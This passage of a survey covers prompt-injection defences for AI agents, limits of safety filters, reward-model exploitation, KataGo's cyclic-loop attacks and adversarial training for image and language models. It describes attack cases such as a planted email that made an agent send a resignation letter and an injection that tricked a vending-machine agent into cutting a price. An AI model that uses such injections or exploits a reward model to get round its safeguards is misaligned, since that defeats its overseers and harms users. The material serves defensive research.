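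The theorem shows only that such filters can't protect some models. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof, which is built to decode hidden puzzles, is contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. The attack that scattered a question across a computer program is probably a better reason to take the theorem seriously, because it also worked when the model reassembled a request that the input filter had failed to recognize.

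Checking the output is a different problem, because a model has to write out a dangerous recipe to give it away. Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their theorem about outputs concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. For such answers, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. Weapons recipes are usually closer to the easy case, unless the model encodes them.

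The linear probe in Anthropic's system also falls outside the theorem's assumptions. It reads the model's internal activations after the model has decoded the prompt, whereas the theorem's filters don't have access to the model's internals. This removes the advantage that the proof gives the attacker, though it doesn't prove that a probe will catch every attack.

Limiting a model's permissions prevents harm without requiring the model to recognize it. For example, a thief can't trick an agent that lacks permission to send money into sending it, however well the thief disguises the prompt.

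### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database its commands separately from the form's contents, so that it never runs the contents as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no such separation, and predicts the next token.

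The separation therefore has to happen outside the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. *Twin Agent* (2026) groups CaMeL and several other designs with the "Dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting time in Ana's latest email and add it to the calendar.

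1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the time and creates a calendar entry.
2. Another model reads the email and returns the time. This model can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks a policy. For example, the policy might forbid sending private files to an address that came from an email.

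If Ana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the model that reads it may be fooled. But the program has no step that forwards anything, and the fooled model can't add one. The attacker can still make the model return the wrong time.

This guarantee about the agent's actions holds for every possible email, but it doesn't ensure that what the agent reports is true. The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software and policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes writing the planner's programs in Python, because features of the language make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that someone has to write a policy for each task stating what an agent may release.

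Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap is likely to be wider when the right action depends on what the agent reads, because no planner can write a program for "do what my manager asks in this email" without seeing the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared 41 defences and found that some can't handle such tasks, or need a person to help. It also found that 33 of them require extra computation and 18 rely heavily on an additional language model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that isolating untrusted material makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources.

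A simpler design gives the tools to one agent and the untrusted material to another. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Two of them (0.31%) still worked after the separation, and none worked once the agents could exchange only structured messages, which strip out persuasive wording. However, the attacks were written for the original agent and nobody adapted them to the new design, so the hard limits on each agent's tools are a better reason for confidence than the zero success rate.

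Attackers may also find a route that the designers overlooked. *MATRA* (2026), a study of ways to attack OpenClaw, recommends limiting network access, tools and database permissions. But in one scenario, where a malicious customer tries to steal data, running the agent's commands in a container didn't stop the data from leaving through ordinary messages or links in displayed text, so each route needed its own control.

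David C relays a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools. The rule is easy to apply to a summarizer, but it would prevent agents from doing much of what people want them to do. It also doesn't help against jailbreaks in which the model's answer is itself the harm.

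### Watching for attackers and patching quickly

Attackers often need many attempts to find an attack that works, which gives the defender a chance to notice them. A system can store each account's recent queries and flag a long series of near-duplicates. David C recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because they may reveal someone who is still refining an attack.

This works better if the network is harder to fool. *SecPO* (2026) used a form of adversarial training against prompt injection that raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. An extra $29 won't deter a thief who expects to steal thousands, but 227 attempts from one account should be fairly easy to spot.

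Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by spreading their queries over many accounts or practising elsewhere. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a model trained to attack other models refined its attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It then used them on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. Users may not notice a successful attack either, because an agent can still complete their task. This happened in 75 of 140 successful attacks in one set of tests in *SecPO*.

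Other defences aim to fix a weakness soon after someone finds it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its web browser, whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. An automated attacker writes an injection, tests it on a simulated agent, and revises it. It has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist such attacks and adjusts the safeguards around it.

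Rapid patching doesn't help the first victim of an attack the company hasn't found, so it is much better suited to reversible harms. Patches also need upkeep, since a later update may undo them.

### Whether prompt injection can be fully prevented

Official bodies and OpenAI have acknowledged this problem. David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and warns against products that claim to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. In the same month, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people.

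The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognize scams but only the company can fix its model. The point about responsibility is fair, but it doesn't show that a complete fix exists.

Government agencies gave similar warnings in 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. The guidance comes from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). It calls for "a layered defence and strict access controls", according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, called prompt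 injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

Results from the second half of 2026 are better, but they don't overturn these judgements. In July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own messages. The model had been trained on attacks generated by GPT-Red, so the figure may not hold for other attackers. OpenAI still planned to keep its layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

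Agents mostly face indirect injections, which are hidden in web pages, emails and files. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that these injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against the same model in OpenAI's tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

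Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. He argues that some 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too. All of these are expert judgements about current language models, and nobody has proved that a future design couldn't separate instructions from data.

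### When the helper model can be fooled

Classifiers that guard a model are also networks that attackers can fool. The same problem arises in training, where developers often use a second model to score the main model's answers. Usually, people rate a sample of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model isn't robust, the main model may learn to exploit its mistakes.

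Adam Gleave, who helped discover how to beat superhuman Go programs, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debated online in 2023 how much this matters. Greenblatt argued that it mostly means developers need more data. When the main model produces an answer that the reward model rates too highly, people mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to reduce the amount of data they need. Greenblatt also doubted that occasionally learning an exploit would have much effect on the main model's general behavior. He expected a similar argument to hold for more complex schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

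Gleave mostly agreed about the simple case. At worst, the main model would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought the extra data could be a serious obstacle, because the amount required might grow exponentially if the helper was fragile and only linearly if it was robust. He also doubted that the models of the time were well aligned despite all the feedback they had received, and suspected that some tasks would need far more feedback.

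Gleave's main objection was that Greenblatt's argument requires someone to notice when the helper is wrong, and nobody may be able to do so on tasks that are too complex for people to judge. As a possible solution, he suggested having the helper answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs and leaving them to a slower oversight process. He thought the problem of detecting such inputs was far from solved, but perhaps easier than achieving full robustness, which he suspected was impossible.

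Greenblatt's argument is convincing where people can check the answers and correct the helper before its mistakes cause harm. It doesn't extend to a classifier that guards a deployed agent, and Greenblatt didn't claim that it did. People can use a missed attack to retrain the classifier, but they may not be able to recover the money or data the agent has already sent.

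## Whether targeted defences generalise in Go

Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about how much extra training it takes to correct a network that attackers can fool. Some of the best measurements come from experiments that Gleave helped run on the board game Go. The researchers tested whether a Go program that had learned to withstand one kind of attack could also withstand new attacks of that kind.

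### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, plays far better than people. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why KataGo should be easier to protect than an image classifier or a chatbot. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which leaves at most 362 choices per turn. KataGo also trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Strong play and robust play don't inherently conflict, because a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. People also understand the best-known attack well enough to teach a beginner how to avoid it.

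The geometric argument that vulnerable inputs are unavoidable doesn't apply here either, because a perfect strategy exists for Go, as it does for any finite game without chance or hidden information. But proving that a program never loses from a winning position would come close to solving Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6, so researchers can only test programs on the full board.

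KataGo's lead over people is large but limited. In 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, won two of three games against it with a head start worth about 18 points. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, says the organizers had turned down some of KataGo's features for handicap games.

### Capture, loops and search

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

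In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a closed loop, known as a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo continues to rate the loop as safe. By the time the rating changes, the loop cannot be saved, and its capture usually decides the game. KataGo could prevent this simply by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

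KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search plays out possible continuations, and each step that examines a position is called a visit. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with only 64 visits per move, KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 play above the highest human rating on record. More visits give KataGo a better chance of detecting a trap in time, so an attack that works at 65,536 visits is more serious than one that works only at 512.

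### How researchers trained the attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) introduced the cyclic attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights.

1. The attacking network starts with random weights and plays against an early version of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
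3. When it searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers give it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when this could cost it the game, and trained another attacker, which learned the cyclic attack. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, after training with less than 14% as much compute as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put the compute figure at 10%.

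Even amateurs beat the attacker, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Other programs share this weakness. In an online discussion with Wu, Wang's team reported that the attacker, without retraining, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play above human level. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should win essentially none. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, also beat Leela Zero by carrying out the attack by hand.

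### Three defences and their results

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They judged robustness by whether a program makes losing blunders that a competent person would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats it, and whether extra search helps it escape traps.

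The compute used for each attack was measured as a share of the compute used to train the defended program. An attacker who uses 100% could train an equally strong program and win about half the games without exploiting any particular weakness. An attack that wins most games with 10% is therefore much stronger evidence of a weakness than one that needs nearly as much compute as the program itself.

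| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Relative compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, June 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Same | Same | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
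| Same | Gift attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth attacker in the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attack | 512 | 393% | 2.5% |
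| Same | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The visit counts are for the defended program, and the attacker always used 600 visits. The compute figures include the compute used for any earlier attacker that the researchers started from.

### Hand-made positions

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. This eventually stopped the original attacker from winning any games. But after Wang's team retrained it against the May 2023 network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

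By December 2023 KataGo had done more than three times as much of this training, but another retrained attacker still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to the training in February 2024, and the attacker's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker, which builds a larger, oblong loop. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

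The new attacker also took little compute to train. Because it started from an earlier attacker, it needed only 293 more GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by a graphics processor, here a V100), less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the May 2024 network. The 9% in the table also includes the compute used to train the attackers it built on.

Pelrine could copy these attacks without a computer's help during the game. He used the oblong loop to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try. The attack originally trained against that network was harder to copy, and took him more than 20 tries even when the network used only 512 visits. The program behind that attack nearly always built the same shape inside the loop, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the defence had left it fewer ways to win.

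They also found a weakness that doesn't involve loops. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would then need to capture one stone back, but this would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, so an attacker's group that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% as much compute as the network, but it became much less effective above 1,024 visits. After Wu added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

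### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training in which the attacker and defender take turns training. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then retrained the attacker against the improved defender.

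Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, whose games were still in its training data. But the ninth attacker, which the final defender had not trained against, won 59% of games against that defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the attackers together took 26% as much compute as the defender, and the ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or about 4% as much.

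Someone attacking a finished program wouldn't normally have access to the earlier defenders, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against only the final one, using 5% and 9% as much compute as the defender. The attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made the program harder to attack, provided it had time to search.

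All the attackers in the series used loops, but the group inside the loop was very large in some rounds and small in others. The ninth attacker settled on a compact diamond shape. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn the variations largely one by one.

Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defender against them. This is encouraging in one way, since fixing a known attack takes relatively little compute. But a defender who wants to stay ahead of new attacks also needs the compute to search for them.

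The training also weakened the network's play somewhat. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues put the loss at 107 points on the Elo rating scale, which still leaves the defender more than 1,000 points above the best human rating on record. In preliminary experiments, ordinary play often got much worse when KataGo's games against itself made up 80% or less of the training data, and the network learned the defence more slowly when they made up 95% or more. The researchers chose about 90%, accepting in advance that the network would lose some strength. Training a real network evidently involves a tradeoff between playing strength and how fast it learns the defence, though a perfect player would not face one.

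KataGo's official networks got stronger over the same period, with well under 1% of their training games starting from cyclic positions. This suggests that the smaller share of such games did little harm, though the networks might have become even stronger without them.

### Wu's explanation

Wu suggested in 2023 that KataGo had learned a local rule for counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for large loops. KataGo was then a convolutional network, in which most information about the board passes from each point to its neighbours, one layer at a time. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

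If the group branches like a tree, the count includes each liberty once. In a loop, the count can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. For example, a loop with four liberties left would seem to have twelve if the count went round three times. The network would then rate the loop as safe when it was four moves from capture.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large loops of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to reward the harder method. The best evidence for this account is that editing the position to break the loop often removes KataGo's mistake, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, and had no firm view on whether a transformer would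 do better.

### Vision transformers

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was the cause by building a Go program around a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into small patches and uses attention to combine information from patches any distance apart in a single step. They trained the program from scratch on games against itself, without any hand-made loops. They estimate that it plays slightly below the best human rating on record at 32,768 visits and slightly above it at 65,536.

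Without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The table lists the attack's training compute as 467% of the transformer's because the transformer took little compute to train and the figure includes the original attack. Retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, still 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer, so this experiment doesn't show that the transformer can be attacked from scratch with little compute.

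The transformer makes the same mistake. On an 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues set up a winning position for Black that contained a loop. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly too. It had become vulnerable to both the original and retrained attackers early in training, and this vulnerability showed no sign of falling as the transformer got stronger.

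A network can therefore have this weakness without convolution, but the rest of Wu's explanation could still be right. The transformer also learned from games in which large loops were rare, so its training did just as little to teach it the correct rule. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, which is unlikely to exploit its mistakes.

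ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, has done better. Ju, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) and compared a ten-block version with a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. They played each against the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a loop. Over 720 games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also played better in general, winning 60.9% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

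This is a real improvement, but robustness was tested only in a limited way, because Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against ResTNet. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had reduced the same attacker's win rate to zero, yet retrained attackers still beat the resulting networks. Ju and colleagues' two full-board networks also learned from a million human games, so the result doesn't show whether ResTNet would avoid the weakness if it learned through self-play.

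The newest KataGo networks with published attacks against them date from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks released from that month onwards. In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis that uses these networks, says in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they make "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but the announcement doesn't mention attacks. No one appears to have published a newly trained attack on the transformer networks. They may be more robust than the 2024 networks, but the vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume so.

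### One flaw or a general weakness

Every published attack that reliably beats KataGo at high search uses a loop, so KataGo may have one persistent flaw that enough varied training would remove. Because defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. To build such a collection, researchers would need faster ways of finding attacks, perhaps including latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal signals. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, which might expose weaknesses that don't show up when it plays itself.

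If KataGo has only one flaw, new attacks should become harder to find as training removes the remaining cases of it. The nine rounds give some support for this. The first attacker needed about 238 GPU-days to reach opponents using 1,024 visits. Several later attackers stalled at between 16 and 64 visits, and the ninth needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. But the official networks show no such trend. Retraining the attacker took 1,098 GPU-days for the December 2023 network and only 293 for the May 2024 one. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to luck and a slow training schedule in the earlier attack, so the figures don't show that KataGo had become easier to attack.

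Wu is more pessimistic. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". The outcome of a fight around a loop depends on the number of liberties, which liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes and sometimes the state of three or four groups at once. The number of combinations grows explosively, so added examples can't cover them all. Gleave similarly worries that the data needed to correct a fragile network might grow exponentially.

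The pass and gift attacks also suggest that loops are not the only problem. Loops may be prominent partly because most of the later attackers began as copies of one that already used them. Tseng and colleagues started two others from an early version that had not yet learned to use loops. One learned the gift attack, and the other learned a new kind of loop. But the pass and gift attacks both fail when KataGo searches deeply, so the evidence for a general weakness is much stronger at low search than at the settings where KataGo plays best.

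Results on smaller boards fit both views. Tseng and colleagues' attackers won with their characteristic tricks only on boards of at least 11 by 11. On 8 by 8, KataGo's play is probably close to perfect in the main lines. A program may therefore become robust once it has learned nearly every situation that matters, although the evidence is weak because the attackers had little practice on small boards. Learning that much is infeasible on the full board, which has about 10^172 possible positions. People don't need that coverage because they can learn to handle loops from a few examples, but no published experiment has shown a Go network doing the same.

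## Whether targeted defences generalise in image and language models

In Go, training against known attacks stopped those attacks but seldom the next ones that researchers found. Results for image classifiers and language models are more mixed, partly because a defence can generalise in three different ways:

- To new attacks in the class it trained on. A better search method may find a harmful change that the training attack missed, although the budget is the same.
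- To a larger budget. A network trained on pixel changes of up to 4 levels may meet changes of 8.
- To a different class. A network trained on small pixel changes may meet a rotated picture.

Adversarial training has worked best against new attacks within the class it targets. Nasr and colleagues conclude that it gives meaningful robustness if the defender keeps generating attacks against the current network during training, but only against the kinds of attack that the training covers. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks doesn't provide this robustness.

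### From one measure of distance to another

The standard experiment on transfer between attack classes comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They used CIFAR-10 pictures and three kinds of attacker. The ℓ∞ attacker could change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 4 levels out of 255. The ℓ1 attacker could change the values by up to 2,000 levels in total. The third attacker could rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

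The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 classes barely overlap. An ℓ∞ attacker can make changes totalling about 12,300 brightness levels, spread across the picture, which is six times the ℓ1 budget. Under the ℓ1 budget, an attacker can turn seven values from fully dark to fully bright, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit on how much each value can change.

| Possible attacks | Attacks used in training | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy if the attacker can choose either |
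|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | Both | – | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 8.7% |
| ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | Rotation and shift | About 83% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | Both | – | 65.7% |

Whether training against one type of attack protects against another depends on which type is used in training. Networks trained against ℓ1 attacks classified 53.4% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used in their training, but training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against ℓ1 attacks. Training on rotations gave no protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

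Training on both classes worked fairly well. If robustness to one class didn't reduce robustness to the other, the best possible figures in the last column would have been 66.2% and 71.0%, and the networks fell only about five points short. The networks also got every training picture right, which Tramèr and Boneh take to suggest that they were memorizing pictures because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. For a defender, the five-point gap matters less than the drop to 16.4% or 8.7% when training leaves out a class.

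An attacker can also combine changes from different classes. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, the accuracy of the network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. So a network that withstands each of two classes may fail on combinations that neither class contains.

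### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can withstand both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, the correct label is +1 or −1. One number in the input, the strong one, usually equals the label. Each of the d other numbers is a weak signal, η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a classifier that adds up the weak numbers is right 97.7% of the time, because the signals total 200 while the noise in the sum is typically about 100. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each number by 0.04 can reverse every weak signal, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The classifier could instead rely on the strong number, which a change of 0.04 can't flip. But an ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip that number from +1 to −1, although the same budget would barely affect the sum of the weak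 numbers.

No combination of the two helps. Suppose the label is +1 and an ℓ∞ attacker has reversed the weak signals. The result looks exactly like an input labelled −1 in which an ℓ1 attacker has flipped the strong number. No classifier can tell these cases apart, so every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than guessing. A similar argument works for rotations, which can hide the strong number among the weak ones.

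The CIFAR-10 results show that the conflict is far milder for real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such simple data does not necessarily show what is unavoidable in practice. They suspect that networks learn superficial patterns that share some properties with the example. If so, a better-trained network might avoid the conflict.

### A defence fitted to one budget

MNIST shows how a defence can fit its training class too closely. Most pixels in its images of handwritten digits are completely black. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 filtered out values below about 0.3. This is very effective against the training attack, because most black pixels stay below the threshold even after the largest allowed change.

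The filter is a poor defence against other attacks. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past the threshold. An attacker with a larger ℓ∞ budget would presumably succeed too, because the filter does not protect against changes above the threshold.

The filter also makes the network's robustness harder to measure. Small changes to a black pixel have no effect below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would work. The network looked robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against all three distances at once, it also learned to filter its input this way, and its true robust accuracy was only about 50%. Training against a strong gradient-based attack can therefore produce the same useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found in other defences.

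More recent work on images focuses more on attacks the defender didn't train on. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against ℓ∞ attacks and tests them across six datasets on 23 kinds of perturbation, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common kinds of image damage. It also cautions that artificial damage may be a poor guide to the real world. For networks trained from scratch, earlier research found only a weak correlation between robustness to artificial damage and robustness to natural changes in the data.

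Computing every attack at every training step takes more computation as the list of attacks grows, so other researchers try to cover several attack types with less. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that adjust an already trained network, choosing an attack type at each step either at random or according to where the network is weakest. All of these methods need a list of attack types, so they make a defence broader without protecting it against unlisted types.

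### Three ways to train a language model

An attacker can phrase a harmful request in a huge number of ways, so developers of language models depend even more on generalisation. They have tried to achieve it by training on requests, attacks and the model's internal signals.

Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Developers hope that a model that can already interpret language will learn what makes a request harmful, and so refuse wordings it has never seen. This works well for ordinary rewordings. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because attackers search for wordings that the model can interpret but has not learned to refuse.

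Adversarial training for language models adds attack prompts to the training data. It should generalise to new attacks if successful attacks have enough in common. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. Gradients are a much less reliable guide for text than for images, because pixels can change gradually but a token can only be swapped for another. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard method makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens.

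Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words by attacking the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an answer. In its simplest form, the training problem is

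$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is a harmless answer, and θ and ℓ are the model's adjustable numbers and the loss, as before. The attacker chooses $\delta_i$, a limited change to the activations, to make the model give a particular harmful answer. The trainer then adjusts the model to give the harmless one anyway. Mixing in training on ordinary text limits the side effects.

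The case for generalisation is that many different prompts may make a model fail by producing similar activations. If the model can withstand every small change to its activations, the attacker's exact words should matter less. But the training also covers many activations that no real prompt can produce, and it leaves out prompts that change the activations by more than the limit on $\delta_i$ allows.

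Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 with a similar aim. Their training alters the activations that accompany harmful text, so that the model's output becomes incoherent when it starts to write a harmful answer. Every successful jailbreak must make the model write something harmful, so this defence should work whatever method the attacker uses.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

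These arguments are plausible, but the evidence from adaptive attacks is discouraging. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, which relied on added instructions, training, separate detectors or hidden tests. Their attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, or human attackers. They picked whichever method seemed most promising for each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

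Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting reminds an agent which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching reminds it what its user asked for. Old injections from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adaptive injections succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a safety prompt optimized on known jailbreaks, and the success rate of adaptive attacks against it reached 98%. The successful attacks were of the same kind as those that worked on undefended models.

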